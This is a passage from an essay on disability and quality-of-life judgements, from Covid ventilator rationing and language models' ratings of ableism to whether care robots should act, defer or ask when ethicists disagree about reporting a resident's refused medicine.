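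A much larger study, *Explaining the disability paradox* (Fellinghauer, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2012), used a telephone survey of 18,760 people in Switzerland. It covered impairments such as poor sight, everyday limitations such as trouble with shopping or dressing, circumstances such as income and social support, and how people rated their own health. After taking all the other factors into account, the researchers found no direct link between impairment and perceived health. The two were connected only through people's circumstances and everyday limitations. For example, a wheelchair user with a supportive wife and good equipment may have few limitations and consider himself healthy, while an isolated man with the same impairment may not.

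Fellinghauer and colleagues conclude that the paradox seems to disappear once one accounts for people's circumstances. This fits the social model of disability, but their measures were rough. The list of impairments included tiredness and obesity, so about 71% of participants counted as having one. Participants also rated their health, not their lives as a whole.

Surveys that ask about life satisfaction find a clear gap. CDC's *QuickStats* (2023), from the American public health agency, gives these figures for adults in 2022:

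| Satisfaction with life | Disabled adults | Other adults |
|---|---|---|
| Very satisfied | 20.5% | 46.8% |
| Satisfied | 61.2% | 50.3% |
| Dissatisfied | 14.2% | 2.4% |
| Very dissatisfied | 4.1% | 0.5% |

About 82% of disabled adults were satisfied or very satisfied, but disabled adults were also about six times as likely as others to be dissatisfied. *The wellbeing of women and men with and without disabilities* found a similar pattern in 27 low- and middle-income countries. Disabled women were less happy and less satisfied than other women in all 27, and the same was true of men in 20 of the 22 countries with data. The gap was no smaller in the richer countries, which is some evidence against the view that it closes as countries become able to afford ramps and personal assistants, though countries that can afford this support may not provide it.

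### What doctors expect

*Physicians’ Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care* (Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 714 American doctors in seven specialties, with a response rate of 61%. Of these doctors, 82.4% thought people with significant disability had a worse quality of life than other people. Only 40.7% were very confident that they could give disabled patients the same quality of care, and 56.5% strongly agreed that they welcomed disabled patients.

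Iezzoni and colleagues suggest that many doctors may hold biased views. They may well be right, but the 82.4% figure doesn't show it. It combines doctors who answered "a little worse" with those who answered "a lot worse", and a doctor who knew the national satisfaction figures could reasonably have answered "a little worse". The survey also had no questions about quality of life with particular disabilities, and it didn't link doctors' opinions to their treatment decisions.

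A better test is to ask both groups for the same rating. *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* (Gill, 1999) cites a 1994 study in which 86% of people with high-level quadriplegia rated their quality of life as average or better. Only 17% of emergency staff thought they would rate theirs that way if they became quadriplegic. Not Dead Yet, which campaigns against assisted suicide, compiled Gill's list and had a reason to pick striking studies, and emergency staff mostly see people soon after an injury. These factors are unlikely to account for the whole gap of 69 percentage points.

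Patients might use the scale differently from healthy people, for example by comparing themselves with other patients. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* says this happens with some ratings, but that research suggests it can't be the main explanation. The paper also describes two mistakes healthy people make. The first, which psychologists call the focusing illusion, is to concentrate on what a disability would change and forget the rest of life. Someone imagining quadriplegia, for example, thinks about the wheelchair and not about the friends, music and football they would still have. The second is to underestimate how far people adapt.

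Disabled patients can also get worse care for reasons that have little to do with how anyone views their lives. *‘I Am Not The Doctor For You’* (Lagu, Haywood and colleagues, 2022) reports on three focus groups in which some doctors said they had tried to discharge disabled patients from their practices. These doctors felt overwhelmed and thought they weren't paid enough for the accommodations the patients needed.

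### When contentment misleads

Adaptation can also be a reason to distrust what people say. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox's new opinion makes it less frustrated but isn't evidence about the grapes. An adaptive preference is one that a person forms this way, by adjusting to poor options.

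The economist Amartya Sen worried about governments relying on such preferences. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Widows were among the most deprived people in India, and Sen thought they had learned not to see their own health as something to complain about. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water. They weren't angry about this until they learned from a government programme that their conditions could be different.

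According to this argument, even genuine contentment can't show whether people have what they are owed, and if it is the only test, those who expect least will get least. A resident whose care home has put everyone to bed at eight for twenty years may say her evenings are fine. The "moral avatar" that Misselhorn proposes, a robot that learns its user's values, would also learn her low expectations.

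Sen and Nussbaum's capabilities approach is meant to avoid this problem, since it doesn't rely on how contented people are. In *The promise and peril of AI for disability health equity*, Dalal, Teodoro and Rivas Velarde (2026) find that most health AI only partly captures people's capabilities, because it relies on biomedical data and seldom covers autonomy or taking part in social life. A program might count a patient's rehabilitation as a success because she can walk again, even if she can't return to work.

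Some patients and families make a similar point about medical research. In *In the Literature* (2006), a parent who is also a patient discusses the high ratings that teenagers born at extremely low weight gave their own lives. The writer wants facts about conditions and treatments, not ratings that may be "drenched in lemonade", and quotes a social worker who warned against confusing coping with quality of life.

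### What the argument would also rule out

Elizabeth Barnes, an American philosopher, thinks the argument fails when applied to disability, because straight people in a homophobic society could use it to dismiss happy gay people as having adjusted to a sad condition. The dismissal works only if one has already decided that the condition is bad, which is what the two sides dispute. In *The Minority Body* (2016), Barnes defends the view that disability is a way of being different and doesn't by itself make a person worse off.

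Nussbaum's example doesn't have this problem, because malnutrition damages the body whatever people think of it. Critics of Barnes need similar evidence about disability that doesn't assume disability is bad, and they have some. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* cites research showing that becoming disabled can lower people's well-being, sometimes over the long term. Barnes can accept the initial fall, since losing one's sight at forty disrupts a life even if being blind is no worse than seeing. The long-term declines are harder for her to explain, unless poor support or prejudice causes them.

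Observers have limited experience too. *Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome*, a review of 39 studies, reports that these adults rated their lives more highly than carers and other proxies did. It suggests that the adults may have had too few experiences to compare their lives with, but also that the carers, none of whom knew what having Down syndrome was like, may have been comparing these lives with their own.

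Disability activists sometimes distrust choices made under bad conditions. They called David Rivlin's decision to die a phony choice because Michigan wouldn't pay for him to leave his nursing home. Rivlin had said what he was missing and had tried to get it, so the activists were believing his account of his own life, just as they believe disabled people who say they are content.

An observer who discounts a woman's contentment should be able to name a better option that she lacks, and give some reason to think she would want it if she had it. The woman in the care home, for example, might enjoy a late film if anyone offered her one. Someone relying on a disabled person's testimony should likewise check that the person knows about the alternatives. People who become disabled as adults have often lived both kinds of life, so it is hard to dismiss them as Elster's fox. In the case of the muscle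 relaxant, the man is the better judge of how the drug affects his evening, but his doctor probably knows more about what untreated spasms will do to his joints in ten years.

### Rationing intensive care in 2020

In spring 2020, American hospitals feared that Covid-19 would leave them short of ventilators, and many already had rules written by experts for deciding who would get one. In *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19* (2020), Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argued that such rules should aim mainly to save the most lives and the most years of life, and rejected first come, first served. A widely used model policy from the University of Pittsburgh gave patients points for failing organs and for conditions likely to shorten their lives, and gave priority to those with the fewest points.

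Some state protocols were much cruder. Alabama's 2010 protocol described people with severe intellectual disability, advanced dementia or severe brain injury as possibly poor candidates for a ventilator. Tennessee's excluded some people with advanced neuromuscular disease. Disability groups filed complaints against these and other states, objecting to the exclusions, to judgements about quality of life, and to counting years of life, which disadvantages people whose impairments shorten their lives. They also feared that a New York hospital could take away a ventilator that a disabled patient used every day and give it to someone else.

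Another objection concerned SOFA, the score many protocols used to measure organ failure. Part of it comes from the Glasgow Coma Scale, which awards up to 4 points for opening the eyes, 5 for speech and 6 for movement. A fully alert woman with cerebral palsy who doesn't speak might get only 1 point for speech, for a total of 11 out of 15. That adds 2 to her SOFA score, as if her brain were failing. If her illness alone gave her a score of 4, she would now have 6, and the Pittsburgh policy would give her two priority points instead of one, which lowers her priority. As with the muscle relaxant, the policy might be applying a sound principle to a wrong number.

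The Office for Civil Rights, part of the US health department, warned in March 2020 that hospitals must not deny care because of stereotypes or judgements about a disabled person's quality of life. Alabama withdrew its 2010 criteria in April, and Pennsylvania stopped giving patients lower priority for having particular disabilities. That summer, agreements with Tennessee and Utah together ended blanket exclusions, removed long-term life expectancy as a factor, required hospitals to adjust scores such as SOFA for existing impairments, and protected ventilators that patients brought from home.

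Defenders of the guidance answered that it had never endorsed the crude exclusions, and the Pittsburgh policy did avoid them. The legal scholar Govind Persad argued that using medical evidence about survival was lawful and could save more disabled people than ignoring it. Whether it saves more depends on how many disabled patients have a good prognosis, as an invented example shows. Suppose 200 patients need 100 ventilators, and nobody survives without one. Half the patients have an 80% chance of surviving on a ventilator and half have a 20% chance. A lottery saves about 50 people, while choosing by prognosis saves about 80. If 40 of the patients are disabled and 10 of those have the better prognosis, the lottery saves about 7 disabled people and choosing by prognosis saves 8. But if only 5 have the better prognosis, the lottery saves 5 or 6 and choosing by prognosis saves 4.

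Persad's argument therefore depends on how closely disability is linked to poor survival, and on whether hospitals can predict survival. A 2021 study of 675 ventilated Covid-19 patients found that SOFA predicted death only slightly better than chance and less accurately than age alone.

American hospitals mostly avoided formal rationing that spring, so the dispute doesn't show how many people any rule would have saved. Disabled people did find faults that experts had left in place for years, and regulators agreed with them about several. But experience of disability doesn't settle whether a hospital should prefer a patient who would live another thirty years to one who would live five. That is a question about fairness, and disabled people have a strong claim to be heard on it but no special knowledge of the answer.

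### Language models as observers

The language models behind companion robots have learned about disability mostly from what people write. In *I wouldn't say offensive but* (Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues, 2023), 56 disabled people questioned a chatbot in 19 focus groups. When they asked it for stories about disabled people, it wrote about a man in a wheelchair who couldn't cross a street until a little girl carried him, and a man with no legs who succeeded as a comedian and bought two new legs. One participant said, "the bot has a non-disabled mind." Participants objected that the characters were passive, sad or in need of fixing, or were there to inspire other people, though they seldom called the stories offensive.

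Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, compared ratings directly. They collected 175 ableist social media comments and 25 others, and asked 130 disabled people, 60 non-disabled people and four language models to rate how ableist each one was, on a ten-point scale. The average ratings were:

| Rater | Ableist comments | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.15 | 2.23 |
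| Non-disabled people | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Gemini | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Claude | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Llama | 7.34 | 3.21 |

Gemini's ratings were closer to those of the non-disabled raters, while Claude's were harsher than those of the disabled raters. Claude gave 6.6 to a comment explaining that a word is a slur against people with dwarfism, while disabled people rated it 1.33. Another 40 disabled people found the models' explanations generic, clinical and condescending. Gemini called a prayer for God to take away someone's wheelchair "extremely malicious", but a disabled participant thought people who say this may just not realise that someone can need a wheelchair permanently.

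These were models from 2024, and a later study had more favorable results for a different one, OpenAI's GPT-4o. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) asked just over 100 disabled people to compare GPT-4o's comments on ableism in short stories with comments compiled from other disabled people's answers. Participants agreed with both about equally often, but 43.9% preferred GPT-4o's and 23.4% preferred the human ones. The comparison slightly favored GPT-4o because its comments came from one source and were easier to skim, while the researchers had used GPT-4o to help merge several people's answers into the human comments.

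Models can also make disabled lives sound too good. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) compared social media posts that three models wrote as disabled people with real posts from Reddit. The models' posts were often unrealistically positive and left out difficulties that the real ones described. People may be more likely to post when something is wrong, so the real posts may have made their lives seem worse than they were. But a robot that treats its user as brave and cheerful could fail to detect her pain, much as a doctor who expects her to be miserable could overlook that she is content.

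### When disabled people disagree

Consulting disabled people doesn't produce a single view. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) describes a language model test developed with disabled people, who had a veto over which kinds of harm it included. Four evaluators with experience of disability judged 525 answers from three models, with two evaluators for each answer. One answer was advice to a blind person to check an egg by touching the hot pan. The evaluators mostly agreed about physical danger and stereotypes, but 27% of the time the two judging an answer disagreed about whether it was harmful. Their agreement about pity was barely better than chance. Each evaluator also gave the highest harm ratings to categories close to their own disability.

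Smith and colleagues found only modest agreement when people with the same type of disability looked for ableism in the same story. The disabled Americans and Indians in Phutane and Vashistha's study disagreed about compliments. So a designer who asks one disabled adviser whether a robot sounds pitying will get a view that other disabled people may not share. Asking several people and letting users change how the robot talks would be safer. When disabled people agree, as they mostly did about physical danger, the designer has a good reason to make the rule firm.

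Disabled people also disagree about treatment. Many Deaf people see deafness as part of belonging to a community with its own language and don't want a cure, while other people who lose their hearing want it back. The philosopher Susan Wendell, who has a chronic illness, pointed out that ramps and fair treatment don't relieve pain or exhaustion, and that a person can want both equality and a cure. Barnes's view allows for this, since she accepts that a disability can be bad for a particular person. A robot designed never to suggest that disability needs fixing would serve a disabled person badly if it stopped reminding her to take a drug she wanted.

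Even when disabled people want treatment, outsiders may misjudge which treatment they want. In 2004 the researcher Kim Anderson asked 681 people with spinal cord injuries which function they most wanted to regain. People with quadriplegia most often chose the use of their arms and hands, and people with paraplegia most often chose sexual function, though an observer would probably have guessed walking.

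Some people can't tell anyone how their lives are going. The evidence that observers are too gloomy comes almost entirely from people who could answer questions, and it may not hold for someone with advanced dementia or a profound intellectual disability. An articulate wheelchair user has no direct knowledge of such a life either. Relatives and regular carers usually know the person best, but the review of Down syndrome suggests that their ratings may be too low, and a relative who is exhausted or paying the bills may be biased. Their reports are more useful when they describe what the person does. If a woman who no longer speaks turns away from one pill every evening but takes the others, she may have a problem with that pill, and a nurse should check whether it hurts to swallow before anyone records a refusal of care.

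## Whether machines should stay out where people disagree

In the GenEth paper, Anderson and Anderson write that machines shouldn't make decisions where there is "genuine disagreement among ethicists". A year later, they changed this to cases with no consensus "at present", so a ban could end once ethicists agreed. In their paper on healthcare robots, they go further and call it unwise to let machines work at all in a domain where ethicists can't reach a consensus.

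The difference matters if, for example, ethicists agree about every refused medicine except the muscle relaxant. A rule covering single decisions would let the robot keep reminding residents and reporting refused insulin, and leave only the muscle relaxant to somebody else, while a rule covering whole domains might stop it from handling medicines at all because of that one disagreement. In their 2019 reply to critics, published with Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons recommend keeping humans in the loop in cases where "the ethics is not agreed upon", which suggests that they mean single decisions.

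One of their reasons is practical: Susan Anderson (2016), in *If Hollywood has taught us anything, it's that robots need ethics*, warns that letting machines into disputed areas could cause a backlash against all autonomous machines. But the backlash would come from the public, and most people don't know what ethicists think, so a robot could anger them by following a rule that every ethicist accepted. To avoid a backlash, machines should stay out of matters that the public disputes, whether or not ethicists agree. A better reason is that the Andersons' method depends on ethicists' verdicts, and when ethicists disagree about a case, there is no agreed verdict to enter into GenEth.

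### An answer to the charge that ethics is too contested

If a critic points out that ethicists have argued about abortion for decades, the Andersons can use the rule to reply that no care robot should be deciding about abortion. To weaken the proposal, a critic has to find a dispute about something robots would actually do, such as reporting that someone has refused a pill.

This defence works, but it makes the proposal's value depend on how much ethicists agree. If they turned out to disagree about most of a care robot's work, the Andersons could keep their principles, but there would be hardly any robots to apply them to.

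They also don't say how much agreement makes a consensus. Going by the votes in their own test of GenEth, a robot could act on 61% of the questions if it needed all five ethicists to agree, 79% if it needed four, and all of them if it needed only a majority.

### What the rule costs

Tolmeijer and colleagues object that keeping machines out gives up all the good they could do, such as the many accidents driverless cars could prevent. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, agrees that if AI never made decisions on which people morally disagree, we would lose most of its benefits, including its speed and ability to handle complex data.

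The rule's drawbacks depend largely on whether a person can take over in time. People disagree about whom a driverless car should protect in an unavoidable crash, and the car can't wait for an answer. Fabio Fossa, another contributor to the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, points out that such machines work much faster than a human could respond. The rule would therefore keep these cars off the road or need an exception for crashes. A nurse usually has minutes or hours to deal with a refused pill, so passing the decision to her is much less of a problem. Even so, Fossa notes that a machine that stopped whenever a moral question came up would not be autonomous, and that fewer people would want it.

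Tolmeijer and colleagues also think that a ban does nothing to encourage people to resolve their disagreement. The Andersons have a partial answer, because GenEth can show exactly what ethicists disagree about. This helps people who already want to settle the matter, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to settle it. A ban would give manufacturers a reason, since they couldn't sell a robot for disputed work until ethicists agreed, but it would also tempt them to pick ethicists who already agreed.

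### A silent robot

Not acting is also a moral choice, and this is the objection that most affects the case of the refused pill. Tolmeijer and colleagues mention the distinction between active and passive euthanasia, where a doctor who lets a patient die has still made a decision.

If ethicists disagree about whether the robot should notify the overseer, it has no neutral option once the resident has refused medicine. If it withdraws and says nothing, it does what one side wanted, and if it hands the decision to a nurse, she learns about the refusal, as the other side wanted. The home could keep the robot away from medicines altogether, but then a member of staff would face the same choice, or on a badly staffed night nobody would notice the refusal.

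A nurse who is supposed to check that residents take their insulin can't excuse her silence about a missed dose by saying that it's worse to do harm than to allow it. That is a better excuse for a bystander. The home has given the robot the same job as the nurse, so the excuse doesn't justify the robot's silence either.

Sometimes a machine intervenes most by continuing what it was already doing. Fossa imagines a robot that feeds a woman whose illness has weakened her body but not her judgement. She decides to stop eating. If the robot keeps feeding her, it does so against her will.

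### Machines without a domain

Susan Anderson expects a machine's principles to depend on its job. A search and rescue robot has to decide which victims to look for first, while an eldercare robot has to respect one person's autonomy. But a general-purpose language model has no single job. The same model may help one person with a tax form, discuss abortion with another, and run a robot whose user has refused a pill.

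A rule covering whole domains would ban these models outright, since some of their conversations are bound to reach disputed matters. A rule for single decisions could work in theory, but the model would have to identify which questions ethicists dispute. Erica Neely, also writing with Poulsen and colleagues, thinks it would be impractical, and perhaps undesirable, for a human to step in every time a general-purpose machine interacted with someone.

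But a model can explain both sides of the abortion debate without deciding it for anyone, and OpenAI has mostly taken this approach. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* encourages thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions, without promoting an agenda. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes the company as saying that refusing to discuss a topic "is itself a form of agenda", which is close to Tolmeijer and colleagues' point about not acting. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists rules that include assuming an objective point of view and treating no topic as off limits, apart from a separate set of restrictions.

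Anthropic's approach is further from the Andersons' rule. Anthropic wants Claude to show skill and judgement in real decisions, "including in the context of moral uncertainty and disagreement", where the Andersons would have a machine withdraw.

Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov give some support to the Andersons' caution. According to MINT's summary of their argument, *Paper in AI & Society (2025)*, developers have three leading ways to give models values: asking large numbers of people, training on people's ratings of answers, and training on a written constitution. Schuster and Kilov think that where people reasonably disagree, none of these methods provides enough reason to believe a model's controversial answers or enough political legitimacy to impose them.

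Their criticism matters less when a model only sets out the arguments. But a companion robot that runs on a language model has to decide whether to message the resident's daughter, and a balanced summary won't help it choose. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) may offer part of the answer in its chain of command, which governs how a model reconciles conflicting instructions. According to Maginative, OpenAI's rules come first, then the developer's, then the user's. If OpenAI's rules leave the matter open and the robot's maker wants it to report refused pills, the maker's instruction takes priority over the resident's objection.

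### Whose disagreement counts

The Andersons' rule is only about disagreement among ethicists, while Robinson is concerned with disagreement among "decision subjects", the people a decision affects in a morally significant way. The two approaches can give opposite results, for example when every ethicist on a panel agrees that the robot should report a man who refuses his muscle relaxant, but most people with spinal cord injuries think it shouldn't.

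If only disagreement among ethicists counts, the robot reports him. The rule then protects disabled people only when some ethicist has already seen the problem. If ethicists share a false assumption about disability, they will agree with each other, and the rule will give disabled people no protection.

Even on this reading, the rule may be stricter than it looks. Bioethicists disagree about whether blindness would be a disadvantage in a justly designed society. A harm score that depends on how bad an impairment is therefore depends on a disputed question, and the robot arguably shouldn't act on that score. But a doctor supplies the score, and nobody checks whether ethicists would agree with it.

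If the dissent of an affected group does count, the Andersons already have an answer to much of the disability objection, because a group that a rule doesn't fit could stop robots from applying it. But robots might then be allowed to do very little. If each person consulted has an independent 5% chance of objecting to a rule, the chance that at least one objects is 23% among five people, 64% among 20 and over 99% among 100. Nurses and relatives are affected too, so their objections would also count. And some disabled people want what others oppose. A woman with epilepsy might want the robot to report every missed dose, because missing one could bring on a seizure, and a ban would prevent that.

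It seems right to count the dissent without treating every objection as a veto. The right response depends on whether the group disputes the scores or the weight given to them. If people with spinal cord injuries say the ethicists have overestimated the harm of a missed dose, they are reporting something they know well, and the robot shouldn't rely on that score until somebody has checked it. If they accept the score but give privacy more weight, they are asking for a say in the decision. Nurses and relatives can ask for one too, but the person whose pill it is has the strongest claim.

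Someone also has to look for dissent before it can be counted. Alan Winfield thinks that if robots with explicit ethical principles ever became practical, there should first be a public consultation, then closer regulation than other robots get. The consultation would give people a chance to object before a robot had reported anyone.

### Withdraw, wait or ask

A robot could do at least three things when the man refuses his muscle relaxant and nobody agrees about the harm. It could withdraw, take the action that is easiest to undo, or ask him.

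The machine can't stay out of the dispute by withdrawing, because it would either say nothing, as the man wants, or call the nurse, as his doctor wants.

The second option works better. The robot can't take back what it has told the nurse, but if it keeps quiet at eight o'clock, it can still tell her at nine. An hour's delay probably does little harm with a muscle relaxant, but with insulin it may do lasting damage, so the robot should tell her. The same test can justify taking control from somebody. Poulsen describes a wheelchair that locks its user out of the controls when he is about to hit someone. He will recover from losing control sooner than the other person would recover from a broken leg.

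But small delays add up. The man can make up for one missed dose, while ninety may permanently damage his joints, and each evening waiting one more day looks harmless. He may also lose something permanently whichever choice is made, either his privacy or the movement in his joints, and then somebody has to decide which matters more.

The robot would settle the most by asking the patient why he doesn't want the drug and whether he minds the nurse knowing. Better still, somebody could ask him on the day he gets the robot what it should do if he refuses a dose.

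Asking him has limits too. He may have dementia, fear annoying the staff, or change his answer from one month to the next. Asking also isn't neutral, since it assumes that his answer should count for more than his doctor's or his family's. That assumption is well supported for adults who are capable of deciding, because bioethicists strongly agree that they may refuse treatment. The robot could therefore ask first and, if it got no clear answer, do whatever was easiest to undo. It would call the nurse without his agreement only when waiting was dangerous, and somebody would have told him in advance that it would do this.

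### Weighing rival theories

Designers could also build the disagreement into the machine. Robinson discusses a 2017 proposal by Bogosian to make machines "fundamentally uncertain about morality", so that they give some weight to each moral theory. In the most popular version, the machine assigns each theory a probability, multiplies it by how wrong an action would be if that theory were true, and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the lowest total.

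In the muscle relaxant case, the robot might give a probability of 0.6 to the view that the refusal is the man's own business and 0.4 to the view that only his health matters. If reporting him is wrong to degree 10 on the first view and silence is wrong to degree 5 on the second, reporting scores 0.6 × 10 = 6 and silence scores 0.4 × 5 = 2, so the robot keeps quiet. But people who hold the second view might say that silence is wrong to degree 20. Silence would then score 8, and the robot would report him.

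There is no agreed way to convert one moral theory's degrees into another's. Sepielli (2018) lists this among the most serious worries about treating moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. Another is how to assign the probabilities. A third is that people can also be uncertain about how to handle uncertainty, then about how to handle that further uncertainty, and so on without end.

*Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021) starts from people's actual opinions and sorts society into a few classes with distinct moral preferences. If designers used the size of each class as its probability, a minority could win disputes it would lose in a vote. For example, 16% of the population might think reporting is wrong to degree 10, while the other 84% think silence is wrong to degree 1. The total would then be 1.6 against reporting and 0.84 against silence. But somebody has to choose the 10 and the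 1, and a company that wanted its robots to report every refusal could change those numbers to get that result.
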